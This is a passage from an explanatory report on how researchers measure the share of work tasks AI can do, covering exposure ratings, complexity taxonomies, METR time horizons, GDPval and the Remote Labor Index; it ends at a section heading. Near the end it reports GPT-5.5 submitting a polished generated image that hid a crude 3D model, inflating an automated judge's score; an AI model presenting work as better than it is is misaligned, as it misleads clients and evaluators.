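- whether the work leaves a concrete product that someone can grade

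Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink averaged the eight scores and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 100, then averaged the task scores within each occupation, weighted by importance. Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76, just ahead of proofreaders and payroll clerks. Forty-seven occupations scored zero, including dishwashers and stonemasons. The rating excludes robots by design, so the dishwashers' zero is not evidence of what robots can do.

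A score of 76 means that conditions are good for training AI to do the job, not that AI can do 76 percent of it. Developers may never do that training. Averaging can also hide a critical weakness. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink call a simulated setting a prerequisite because training is impractical without one, but a task that scores 1 for simulation and 10 for everything else would still get 87.5 out of 100.

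Across all occupations, their scores have a correlation of 0.91 with the middle exposure score, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they left out the physical tasks, the correlation fell to 0.38. With labels from people rather than GPT-4, the same change lowered it from 0.85 to slightly below zero. The two methods agree that software can't do physical work, but they agree much less about desk work.

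Power plant operators and railroad conductors score high for training and low for exposure. They work with little text, but instruments quickly show whether they made the right decision. Musicians and chief executives score high for exposure and low for training, because an LLM can save them time but people disagree about what counts as a good song or a good strategy. Microbiologists also have high exposure and a low training score, mainly because their laboratory work requires hands. Marriage and family therapists score a few points above the median for training, even though the researchers use the outcome of psychotherapy as an example of a result that professionals dispute. This is probably because so many physical occupations score near zero that the median is low.

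### Which AI tools already exist?

Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026), in *Where can AI be used?*, looked for evidence in existing products. They broke O*NET's tasks into 15,989 smaller activities, each a verb and an object, such as "select method". They arranged these in an ontology whose three main branches are thinking, acting on physical objects, and interacting. They then placed 13,275 AI applications from a directory website, and 20.8 million robots from industry statistics, under the activities these products perform or help with.

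About 92 percent of the applications fell under thinking, and 58 percent created information, such as text or images. Measured by the combined market value of software and robots, information work accounted for 72 percent, physical work for 12 percent, and interaction for 48 percent. These shares overlap because an activity can belong to more than one branch. Much of the interaction consisted of transferring information, so its large share is not evidence that AI can do interpersonal work such as comforting people. Some activities that depend on other people, including collaborating and conferring, had no applications.

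Cai and colleagues assume that if AI can perform a general activity, such as writing, it can probably perform more specific versions of it, such as writing reports and emails. They allow exceptions, such as deeply personal love letters. The assumption is reasonable for finding tasks to test, but the interesting work is often among the exceptions.

Products are also an uncertain guide to what AI can do. There may be a thousand image generators only because they are easy to sell. A lack of products is equally hard to interpret, because Cai and colleagues placed each application under its main activity, so a general chatbot that can do hundreds of things may count for only one of them. In a miscellaneous group of 222 activities that create information, 123 had no application, but an ordinary chatbot may already be able to do many of them.

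The three methods can disagree about a single task, such as writing a chief executive's letter to shareholders. An LLM might halve the writing time, so the task would count as exposed. The same task might score low on suitability for training, because there is no agreed test of a good letter. The ontology would probably show many AI products for writing. None of these methods tests whether an AI can write a letter that the board would accept without changes, which can only be found out by having it write one.

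### People and models as raters

Anyone who rates a task needs to understand both the job and current AI, and few people do. Putka and colleagues point out that averaging many people's ratings removes individual quirks but not ignorance that the raters share. For example, a hundred nurses may all know what a care plan involves and still have little idea what current AI can do.

Researchers can afford to have language models rate every task, but the ratings depend on the model. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a 2026 study by Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico, in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 applied the E0, E1 and E2 labels to the same O*NET tasks. The models agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of the labels. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 with one model to 0.51 with another, more than three times as high.

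Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found closer agreement in their own ratings. Scores from the three models they compared, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, had correlations of about 0.97 for occupations and 0.87 to 0.90 for individual tasks. But a high correlation shows only that the models put the tasks in much the same order. Two teachers can rank a class identically even if one gives everybody 20 extra marks. GLM-5.3 gave the average occupation a score of 33, compared with 29 from each of the other two. That difference hardly affects a ranking of occupations, but a task share depends on the level of the scores as well as their order.

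In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) had four fairly small open models rate all 2,087 detailed work activities on whether AI could do them and how much harm a failure could cause. They then compared the models' ratings with those of 31 experts in technology, law and management, who rated a sample of 100 activities. People and models put the activities in nearly the same order for feasibility, with a correlation of 0.88. They agreed much less about risk, where the correlation was 0.53 for the managers and lawyers and 0.57 for the technologists.

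The agreement about feasibility is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks. Gao and Huang had briefed the managers and lawyers on current AI beforehand, which may have brought their opinions closer to those of the models. Nobody watched an AI attempt the activities, so the people and the models could share mistakes. Gao and Huang's final index is also unsuitable for measuring what AI can do, because it includes risk. An activity in which a failure could kill someone scores zero, however good the AI is at it. Including risk may help predict what employers will automate, but it mixes an AI's ability with people's willingness to rely on it.

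Using models to judge what models can do creates another problem. A model learns about AI largely from text written before its training ended, so its judgments may reflect older systems or exaggerated claims from advertising. Putka and colleagues suggest giving the models an up-to-date summary of what AI can do, but add that a language model could write it.

### O*NET's plans for its own ratings

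For the O*NET programme, Putka and colleagues reviewed 19 main studies of AI's effect on work, 16 of which used O*NET data. Most of the 19 combined ratings of tasks or abilities, though a few relied on job advertisements or records of how people use AI. The reviewers recommend that O*NET consider 16 new indices of its own. Several language models, each run repeatedly, would produce the ratings, and O*NET would update them regularly.

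Most of the indices would come in pairs, one for automation, in which AI does the work without human approval, and one for augmentation, in which AI helps a person who remains responsible. Separating the two would make it easier to measure progress toward AGI, since the E1 and E2 labels mix them. Only automation counts toward a task share that requires the AI to finish the work itself.

Putka and colleagues also want to rate helpful behaviour that O*NET's task lists leave out, such as volunteering to train a new colleague. They expect AI to affect this behaviour much less than it affects tasks. If they are right, the share of tasks overstates how much of a job AI can do. Because O*NET doesn't list such behaviour, they suggest that language models write the lists and then rate them. They plan to check the ratings against older indices and expert opinion, but not against trials of AI on the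 tasks, so O*NET could end up with very consistent ratings that are wrong.

### Vague and compound tasks

Some task statements are too vague to rate. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho give an example from the occupation closest to AI research: "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". This could mean fixing a printer or designing a new kind of computer. A rater who imagines the printer will say AI can do it, but one who imagines the new computer may not.

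Other statements combine several activities. Gao and Huang mention maintaining network security, which involves mental and physical work. An AI that can spot an intruder in the records but can't replace a faulty device can do only part of the task. It scores 0 under a strict rule, but a generous rater may give it 1. To avoid this problem, Gao and Huang use detailed work activities, which they call indivisible. Yet their own example, examining a crime scene to obtain evidence, includes taking photographs, noticing what is out of place and collecting samples without spoiling them.

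Dividing tasks further can remove what makes them difficult. For example, one O*NET task is to select banding methods to identify pairs of chromosomes, from which Cai and colleagues extract the activity "select method". Almost every job involves selecting methods, and an AI that can select a payment method may be unable to select a banding method. The same task can also differ between occupations. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink told their models to take the occupation into account, since drafting a letter is usually routine for a legal secretary but can have serious consequences when a chief executive does it.

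Epoch AI proposes a separate, much more detailed list for AI research. Its first version has more than sixty tasks in six categories, ordered by stage of work. The category for running experiments and systems, for example, includes watching a training run and correcting problems as they appear. Denain, Kwon and Ho divided a task further if they thought AI might take over its parts at very different times. This works better than dividing tasks until they sound simple, because each remaining task is more likely to have a single answer to whether AI can do it.

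Denain, Kwon and Ho also scored each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At a score of 4, AI does most of the task, but a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. Counting tasks that score 4 or 5 as completed gives a higher task share than counting only those that score 5. They admit that their scores are subjective, but the scale shows how much human help each score allows.

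### Old lists and American jobs

Bouquet and Sheffi warn that O*NET's task lists are incomplete and slow to change, so they may miss new kinds of work. Updating the lists can also distort the share. Suppose AI can do five of the ten tasks in a job, or 50 percent. Employers then hand three of those five to software, and O*NET removes them because people no longer do them. The AI can now do two of the remaining seven tasks, or 29 percent, although it hasn't become any worse. A researcher tracking progress should therefore keep scoring the old list alongside the new one.

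Automation may also make some tasks unnecessary. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise a project's main findings. AI systems might share those findings without a memo. A system could then do the research without completing every task on a list drawn from human researchers' work.

O*NET describes American jobs, so its task shares may not apply elsewhere, partly because countries have different mixes of occupations. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that 5.5 percent of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 0.4 percent in low-income countries. Researchers can correct for this by using each country's own employment figures as weights, but differences within an occupation are harder to correct for. A bookkeeper who keeps paper ledgers and collects debts in person does different work from one who spends the day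 using accounting software. A researcher would have to find out what tasks the first bookkeeper does before measuring the share that AI can do.

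## How can tasks be ordered by complexity?

A task share counts an hour of copying addresses the same as an hour of settling a family quarrel. Two machines with equal shares can therefore have very different abilities, since one may do only simple work while the other also does some of the hardest. A researcher could show the difference by giving each task a level of complexity and calculating a separate share for each level. The level could depend on what the task demands of a person, how hard it is to automate, or how long a person takes to do it. These measures often rank tasks differently.

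### Three scales from education

In 1956 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom and a committee of American university examiners published a taxonomy of what students learn to do with knowledge. They wanted examiners at different universities to be able to exchange questions and know what each one tested. David Krathwohl, Bloom and Bertram Masia added a taxonomy of attitudes and values in 1964. Elizabeth Simpson, who worked in home economics education, published one for physical skills in 1972.

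| Level | Cognitive (1956) | Cognitive (revised 2001) | Affective (1964) | Psychomotor (1972) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knowledge | Remember | Receiving | Perception |
| 2 | Comprehension | Understand | Responding | Set |
| 3 | Application | Apply | Valuing | Guided response |
| 4 | Analysis | Analyse | Organisation | Mechanism |
| 5 | Synthesis | Evaluate | Characterisation | Complex overt response |
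| 6 | Evaluation | Create | | Adaptation |
| 7 | | | | Origination |

The cognitive levels run from recalling a fact to producing something new. The affective levels run from paying attention to something (receiving) to taking part in it (responding), considering it worthwhile (valuing), settling conflicts among one's values (organisation) and consistently acting on them (characterisation). The psychomotor scale starts with noticing the cues for a movement, getting ready to make it (set) and copying an instructor. The movement then becomes a habit (mechanism) and later part of a smooth, difficult performance (complex overt response). At the top two levels, the person adapts the movement to unusual conditions and invents new movements.

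Bloom's committee thought that each cognitive level built on those below it, so that a student who could analyse a poem could also explain it and recall its main events. The evidence for this is weak. G. M. Seddon reviewed the research in 1978 and concluded that nobody had shown whether the levels formed such a hierarchy. In the 2001 revision, Lorin Anderson, Krathwohl and their colleagues swapped the top two levels and allowed the categories to overlap, though they still expected the levels to become more complex on the whole. Researchers have done much less to test the order of the affective and psychomotor levels.

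The level of a task also depends on what the learner already knows. Proving a theorem takes creativity if a student finds the proof herself, but only memory if she saw it in class. This is a serious problem for testing AI, because language models are trained on so much text that examiners seldom know which answers were in a model's training data.

### Six tasks from one nurse's shift

A nurse may work in all three domains in a single shift. The levels below are plausible, but a nursing teacher could dispute several of them.

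| Task | Cognitive | Affective | Psychomotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording vital signs | Apply | Receiving | Mechanism |
| Revising a care plan | Evaluate or create | Valuing | Almost none |
| Calming a frightened patient | Analyse | Responding or valuing | Almost none |
| Mediating a family dispute over end-of-life care | Evaluate | Organisation | Almost none |
| Drawing blood | Apply | Responding | Complex overt response |
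| Turning a heavy patient with lines attached | Analyse | Responding | Adaptation |

The nurse records vital signs by following a set procedure to measure pulse, temperature and blood pressure. Revising a care plan requires her to judge whether the current care is working and devise a better plan. But if her hospital has a standard plan for each diagnosis, she may only have to pick one from a list, which is closer to application than to creation.

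Simpson's levels describe stages in learning a movement, so a task's level depends on who performs it. In drawing blood, for example, a student following an instructor's directions is at guided response, while an experienced nurse works smoothly and adapts when a vein is hard to find.

A worse problem with Krathwohl's scale is that it grades how deeply a person holds a value, not how skilfully she deals with other people. A devoted nurse may frighten patients whom a less devoted colleague could calm. Calming a patient could count as responding, because the nurse reacts to his fear, or as valuing, because she cares about it, but neither label shows how difficult he is to calm.

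The end-of-life dispute fits the scale better. One daughter may want every possible treatment for her father, while the other wants him to die at home. The nurse has to reconcile her duty to the patient with her sympathy for both daughters, which Krathwohl calls organisation. She also needs enough medical judgement to tell them what each choice would involve.

Turning a heavy patient requires abilities from all three domains at once. The nurse works out which way to roll him so that no drip or catheter comes loose, reassures him while he is in pain, and moves him with a colleague's help. A machine that plans the turn perfectly but can't lift the patient has not completed the task, so averaging its abilities across the three domains would be misleading.

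The three scales also do not put every task in a single order. One task is clearly more complex than another only if it is higher in at least one domain and no lower in the others. By this rule, turning the patient is more complex than recording his vital signs. But compared with turning him, revising his care plan is higher in the cognitive domain and lower in the psychomotor domain, so neither task is more complex overall. Mathematicians call this a partial order. To get a single ranking, a researcher would have to decide how to weigh evaluation against adaptation, and the taxonomies offer no way to do that. It is safer to report a separate share for each level in each domain.

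### Bloom's levels as a test for AI

Chassang, Thomsen and colleagues (2021), in *An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for helping benefit-risk assessment*, used the revised cognitive levels in a scheme for classifying AI systems and their risks. They suggested adding the affective taxonomy and Simpson's psychomotor taxonomy, particularly for robots. They cite a 2016 study by J. Parker and S. Jaeger, which covered all three domains and concluded that machines had about half of humans' learning abilities, though no machine had all of them. That study is far too old to show what AI can do now, but it is a rare attempt to apply all three taxonomies to machines.

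Chassang and colleagues also gave criteria for judging a system's answers at each cognitive level. At the lowest level, the answer has to be identical to the one the system memorised. At the next, it only needs to have the same meaning. At the top two levels, evaluating and creating, the answer has to be relevant, scientifically viable and original, so an examiner couldn't use these criteria to tell those two levels apart.

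Neema, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence*, adapted Bloom's levels to the design of physical systems such as aircraft and heating equipment. They considered models of how novices become experts, but an examiner who uses those has to watch someone work over a long period. Questions at Bloom's levels are much easier to turn into a test. Many of their example questions concern a drone with four propellers:

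- **Remember:** What is the equation for a propeller's thrust?
- **Understand:** What are the propeller's diameter and pitch in this design?
- **Apply:** How much more thrust would a 20-inch propeller give than an 18-inch one at the same speed?
- **Analyse:** Why might the drone have too little thrust at a weight of 12 kg?
- **Create:** Design a drone that carries 6 kg, hovers for at least 12 minutes and draws no more than 22 amps per motor.
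- **Reflect:** A drone that you designed for efficient cruising climbed badly at high altitude. Which of your assumptions may have been wrong?

The "apply" question has a single answer. Thrust is proportional to the fourth power of the diameter, and (20/18)⁴ is about 1.52, so the larger propeller gives 52 percent more thrust. Software can mark answers like this. At the next two levels, a simulation can test whether a repair works or a design meets its requirements. Neema and colleagues expect that people will often have to mark the answers at the "reflect" level. They did not report scores for any AI system.

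They give a better reason for this order than Bloom's authority. The lower levels mostly involve predicting how a given design will perform, while the higher ones involve finding a design that meets given requirements. Finding a design is usually harder, because many designs may meet the requirements and engineering software can generally only predict how a given design will perform. Higher levels also leave more of the problem open, so the engineer has to decide what to measure and which goals matter most.

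The order of their top two levels is less convincing. They place "create" below "reflect", as Bloom's committee placed synthesis below evaluation, but the 2001 revision reversed that order. A language model could answer the question about altitude with a plausible list of common mistakes, whereas a new drone has to meet several numerical requirements at once. The sample answer to the design question seems to miss one of them. It specifies a 12,000 mAh battery and four motors that each draw 19 to 21 amps. If they draw that much while hovering, as the stated thrust suggests, the total is about 80 amps and the battery lasts nine minutes instead of twelve.

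### Thinking, handling and permission

An AI may be unable to help with a task because the thinking is too hard, the task requires a body, or rules restrict the use of AI. In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) rate these obstacles with their CDR framework, which has a separate scale from 0 to 4 for each of cognitive complexity, deployment difficulty and regulatory restriction.

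| Level | Cognitive complexity (C) | Deployment difficulty (D) | Regulatory restriction (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is obvious what to do | Purely digital | None |
| 1 | A manual could cover the whole procedure | Sensing or moving around, without handling objects | Customers expect a certain kind of professional |
| 2 | A manual could give guidelines, but the worker needs judgement | Handling objects in a controlled setting | Professional standards or legal liability |
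| 3 | Only a specialist can do it | Handling objects in an unpredictable setting | A law limits who may do it |
| 4 | The worker creates methods that others can follow | Perceiving, moving and handling at once under time pressure | The task requires a person by definition, such as sworn testimony |

Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rated 23,850 pairs, each made up of an O*NET task and one of its detailed work activities. Rating pairs separates the parts of compound tasks. For a heating repairer, for example, diagnosing the fault is C2 and D0, while repairing it is C1 and D3. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga instructed the models not to confuse prestige with complexity, since a surgeon who dictates notes from memory is doing C0 work. When the models disagreed, each received the others' reasoning and rated the pair again, and the majority rating became final.

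Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga consider everything up to C2 to be within the reach of current AI. They then estimated how much American working time each group of tasks takes up:

| Tasks included | Share of labour time |
|---|---|
| C0 to C2 | 93.7% |
| C0 to C2, purely digital | 44.7% |
| C0 to C2, purely digital, no professional or legal barrier | 40.2% |

The headline figure of 40.2 percent is the share of labour time left after all three filters. The cognitive filter removes only about 6 percent. The requirement that tasks be purely digital removes another 49 points, and professional and legal barriers remove 4.5 more.

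The 40.2 percent is also based on whether AI could cut a worker's time on a task by at least half, as in the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, not on whether AI could complete the task. This explains why so few tasks face a legal barrier. A law may require a doctor to make a diagnosis, but it doesn't stop her from using AI to read the scan. Many more tasks would have faced a barrier if the question had been whether AI could do them alone.

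The date when AI reaches C2 is also uncertain. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga write that AI has already passed C2, but in their table of projections, AI is still about a year from reaching digital tasks at that level. In the same table, the share accessible in March 2026 was only 16.2 percent, which covers digital tasks up to C1.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga compared their ratings with outside data, but none of the comparisons directly tests the cognitive scale. Whether a task needs any physical interaction predicted with 81 percent accuracy whether Eloundou and colleagues had rated it as unexposed, and adding the cognitive level did not improve the prediction. They checked the regulatory scale against licensing records. The models marked only about half of the tasks in licensed occupations as legally restricted. The researchers expected this because nurses, for example, need a licence to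 give controlled drugs but not to write down a temperature. The models did worse at finding professional standards, which they detected in 4 of 10 occupations that require certification but no licence. The researchers also used data on fatal injuries to check a scale for the consequences of failure, but the final framework omits that scale.

The best evidence for the cognitive scale is that the models apply it fairly consistently. In repeated trials on 420 tasks, two runs gave the same cognitive level about 86 percent of the time. However, for 9 percent of all tasks, the models disagreed at first about whether the level was C2 or C3, the line between what Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga consider within reach and beyond it.

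Even if every rating is right, weighting by labour time means the most complex work barely affects the total. Specialist work at C3 takes up 6.3 percent of labour time, and discovery at C4 0.1 percent. A machine that did everything up to C2, including the physical tasks, would have a share of almost 94 percent even if it could not do the hardest part of a surgeon's or a scientist's job. Reporting the share at each level would show this gap.

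The framework also has no scale for emotional difficulty. If the nurse mediates the family dispute by video call, the task is purely digital, and a rater could put it at C2 because two good mediators might handle it differently. It would then get the same ratings for complexity and deployment as answering a customer's complaint by email.

### The OECD's capability levels

The OECD grades abilities instead of tasks, on nine scales with five levels each. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved and level 5 covers everything humans can do with the ability. Level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for AGI. Experts ordered the levels by difficulty for AI. They used formal tests where these existed, but relied much more on judgement for social interaction, creativity and the higher levels generally.

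| Scale | Level 1 | Level 5 | Rating of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Keyword search | Nuance, humour and lifelong learning | 3 |
| Social interaction | Scripted replies | Fitting into any social setting | 2 |
| Problem solving | Structured problems, such as scheduling | Messy problems that involve people and several fields | 1 to 3, depending on the system and the aspect |
| Creativity | Useful imitation | World-class work on its own initiative | 3 |
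| Metacognition and critical thinking | Picking out relevant facts in a familiar task | Balancing goals and deciding when to delegate or give up | 2 to 3 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Exact storage and retrieval | Combining every kind of learning and memory in real time | 3 |
| Vision | One task in a tightly controlled setting | Everything human vision can do | 3 |

The other two scales are manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence. Overall, the OECD placed current AI between levels 2 and 3 on the indicators.

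The social interaction scale fits a nurse's work better than Krathwohl's does, because it describes behaviour instead of values. At level 2, a system recognises individuals and detects emotion from tone and context. At level 3, it infers what people intend and manages simple group situations. At level 4, it understands how strong an emotion is and judges when to interrupt a group. Calming a frightened patient probably requires level 4. In the OECD's assessment, AI offered generic reassurance instead of adjusting to the emotional weight of a situation.

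Systems at the same level can still differ greatly. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both got a 2 for social interaction, but neither could replace the other. GPT-4o had a strong memory for social information but no body and little social perception. AIBO had a body and some basic perception but was worse at solving social problems.

These ratings are old. The OECD released the indicators in June 2025, but the experts settled the ratings in November 2024, and the rating for metacognition and critical thinking is based on models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026. Until the ratings reflect newer models, the indicators are more useful for describing what each level requires than as evidence of what AI can do now.

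The OECD (2026) connected abilities with jobs by comparing the level each occupation needs with the level AI has reached. The comparison covered roughly 900 occupations, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026). The gap was smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for occupations that require contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding, complex decisions and responsibility.

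This seems to contradict Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, who call C2 "contextual judgment" and consider it within reach, but the two studies measure different things. AI may halve the time a manager needs to prepare a difficult decision and still be far from having every ability the manager's job requires. The OECD's gap is better evidence of whether AI can do the job alone, provided the ratings behind it are up to date.

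### Ordering tasks by the time people need

A simpler way to rank tasks is to time people doing them. Richard Ngo's *t*-AGI compares AI with experts who have a fixed time for each task, from one second to a year or more. *t*-AGI is hard to test because it covers so many kinds of work.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, applies a similar idea to a much narrower set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then has AI systems attempt it without help. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of roughly this form:

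p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b shows how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its 50 percent horizon was about 12 hours, but its 80 percent horizon, which matters much more to anyone planning to leave it unsupervised, was only about 70 minutes. Those figures make b about 0.6, which would give the model roughly a one-in-three chance on a task that takes a person 40 hours.

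The horizons have grown quickly. The 80 percent horizon was about 12 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 that November. In January 2026, METR estimated that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga calculated that at this rate the 80 percent horizon would reach a 40-hour week by mid-2027. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80 percent horizon was doubling more slowly, every 4.2 months, which would move the date to around the end of 2027.

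METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon ran from 5.3 to 65.8 hours, partly because the model failed so few tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Because the Mythos figure is only a lower limit, it does not show whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

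Time is also an imperfect measure of complexity. Copying a thousand addresses may take a day and require no judgement, while a nurse may calm a patient in two minutes by noticing what he is afraid of. Longer tasks give a system more chances to make a mistake, but that doesn't fully explain why it fails at some tasks and not others. If an AI had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 50 percent horizon would be about three times its 80 percent horizon. For Opus 4.6, the ratio is about ten. The uncertainty is large, but a ratio that high suggests that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for the model.

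### Is work that is complex for people hard for machines?

No single ranking of tasks by complexity can predict what a machine can do across different kinds of work. If one could, a researcher could find the most complex task a machine had mastered and assume that it could also do everything simpler. METR's results support a weak version of this idea within software, where AI systems fail more often at tasks that take people longer.

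Mathematics is a clear counterexample. FrontierMath is a set of original problems, many at research level, written by more than 60 mathematicians. According to Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, leading models solved under 2 percent when it appeared in November 2024. By March 2026 the best score was 50 percent on the three easier tiers and 38 percent on the hardest. In September 2026 QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the hardest tier, where very few people could solve even one problem.

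Strawberry picking is the reverse case. Most people can learn it quickly, but Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga place it at D3 because every berry sits differently and bruises under slightly too much force. Robotics researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Social skills can follow it too. The OECD's experts put attracting a waiter's attention at level 4 for social interaction, while structured problems in mathematics and engineering are at level 1 for problem solving.

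Ordering tasks by their difficulty for AI avoids these surprises but has other problems. The OECD's metacognition scale gives as a level 1 example a robot that adapts a soup recipe for guests who can't digest lactose, then finds the ingredients and cooks it. A level 5 example is an assistant that finds a file with a name something like "eclipse" and emails it to a colleague. The scale grades only how much a system has to monitor its own knowledge and choices, so the cooking hardly affects the level. A level for one ability therefore doesn't measure the difficulty of a whole task.

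Such an order also has to change as AI changes. The OECD notes that the level of a shared language test may rise when researchers make the test harder. If researchers moved solved tasks down to level 1 every year, they would always find AI struggling near the top. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh avoid this problem in an economic model by ordering tasks by the computation they require, but nobody knows how much computation some tasks require, such as calming a frightened patient.

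A fixed scale based on what tasks demand of people is more useful for measuring progress, as long as nobody treats it as a forecast of what AI will master next. A machine may be able to revise a care plan before it can reliably take a pulse, so examiners need to test simple tasks even after it has succeeded at complex ones.

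## How much computer-based work does AI complete when tested?

Exposure ratings and complexity levels are mostly judgements about what AI could do. Several research groups have instead given AI systems work to do and had people who know that kind of work judge the results. The scores vary widely. In 2025, the best system in one test matched or beat experienced professionals on almost half the tasks, while the best system in another completed 2.5 percent of the projects. Both tests covered computer-based work and included three of the same AI models.

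### GDPval

OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, it includes the largely digital occupations with the highest total wages. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

They then recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product made by the professional, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. The full set has 1,320 tasks. An expert needs about seven hours for the average task, and the longest take weeks.

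The professional's product is the human baseline. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and files, then ranked unlabelled products from people and AI systems. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts could sometimes guess which product came from an AI, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

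Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. The experts judged 47.6 percent of its products to be as good as the professional's or better. Ties count in the AI's favour, so an AI that equalled the professionals would score above 50 percent. For example, if the graders called a fifth of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, it would score 60 percent.

The graders agreed only 71 percent of the time, so many of the comparisons were probably close or depended on taste. Claude did particularly well on layout and appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Most of GPT-5's losses came from bad formatting. More than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares, which disappeared when Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check images of its pages. Better instructions alone raised its win rate by five percentage points.

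Newer models score much higher on GDPval. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes scores of more than 70 as approaching saturation, the point at which a test can no longer separate the best systems. OpenAI could keep the test useful by comparing new models with strong older ones instead of with people, but the score would then no longer show how AI compares with a human expert.

### The Remote Labor Index

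*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on whole projects that freelancers have already completed. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. They added some projects from other sources and kept 240 in total. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer started with, and the finished work. One project is to redesign an engagement ring around a different stone, with a 3D model and realistic pictures. Another is to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

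The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large ones raised the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633.

Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The AI's work passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly everything fails, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex. The evaluators spent only about 11 minutes on each judgement. That is enough time to notice an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes, but it may not be enough to find a subtle error in an architect's drawing.

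At launch, the best system was Manus, an AI agent, meaning it carries out a series of actions with software instead of only answering questions. It completed 2.5 percent of the projects, or about 6 out of 240. At the prices the freelancers had charged, it earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. That is only 1.2 percent, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

Many failures were obvious. Across all the systems, 46 percent of the work was of poor quality, 36 percent was incomplete, and 18 percent included corrupt, empty or unusable files. Some of the work had more than one problem. The systems succeeded mostly at audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

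By mid-2026, the best score on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* had risen to 15.8 percent, or about 38 projects, achieved by Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was next with 8.33 percent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 6.25 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* had reported an early figure of 16.1 percent for Fable 5. Stronger models have come out since.

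Part of the rise may come from more favourable test conditions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newer models had up to 24 hours for each project and access to more than 30 professional programs, including tools for 3D modelling and video editing. A second AI agent criticised each draft, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out. The spending limit per project rose from $30 for earlier systems to $50 for newer ones, and to $150 for Fable 5. Without testing an old model under the new conditions, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from the models themselves.

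The spending limit also matters for definitions of AGI that include a price. If Fable 5 used the full $150 on every project and completed 15.8 percent of them, each success would cost about $950, well above the $633 that freelancers charged on average. Running Fable 5 may have cost much less than the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to check which projects succeeded.

AI can't yet do that checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, where its verdicts matched those of human evaluators. But it gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 percent, almost three times the rate the human evaluators found. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Finding the mismatch required inspecting the 3D model in the right program.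 The judge still ranked the AI systems in nearly the right order, so it can help compare them, but it can't be used to determine what share of the projects they complete.

### MIT's test of O*NET tasks

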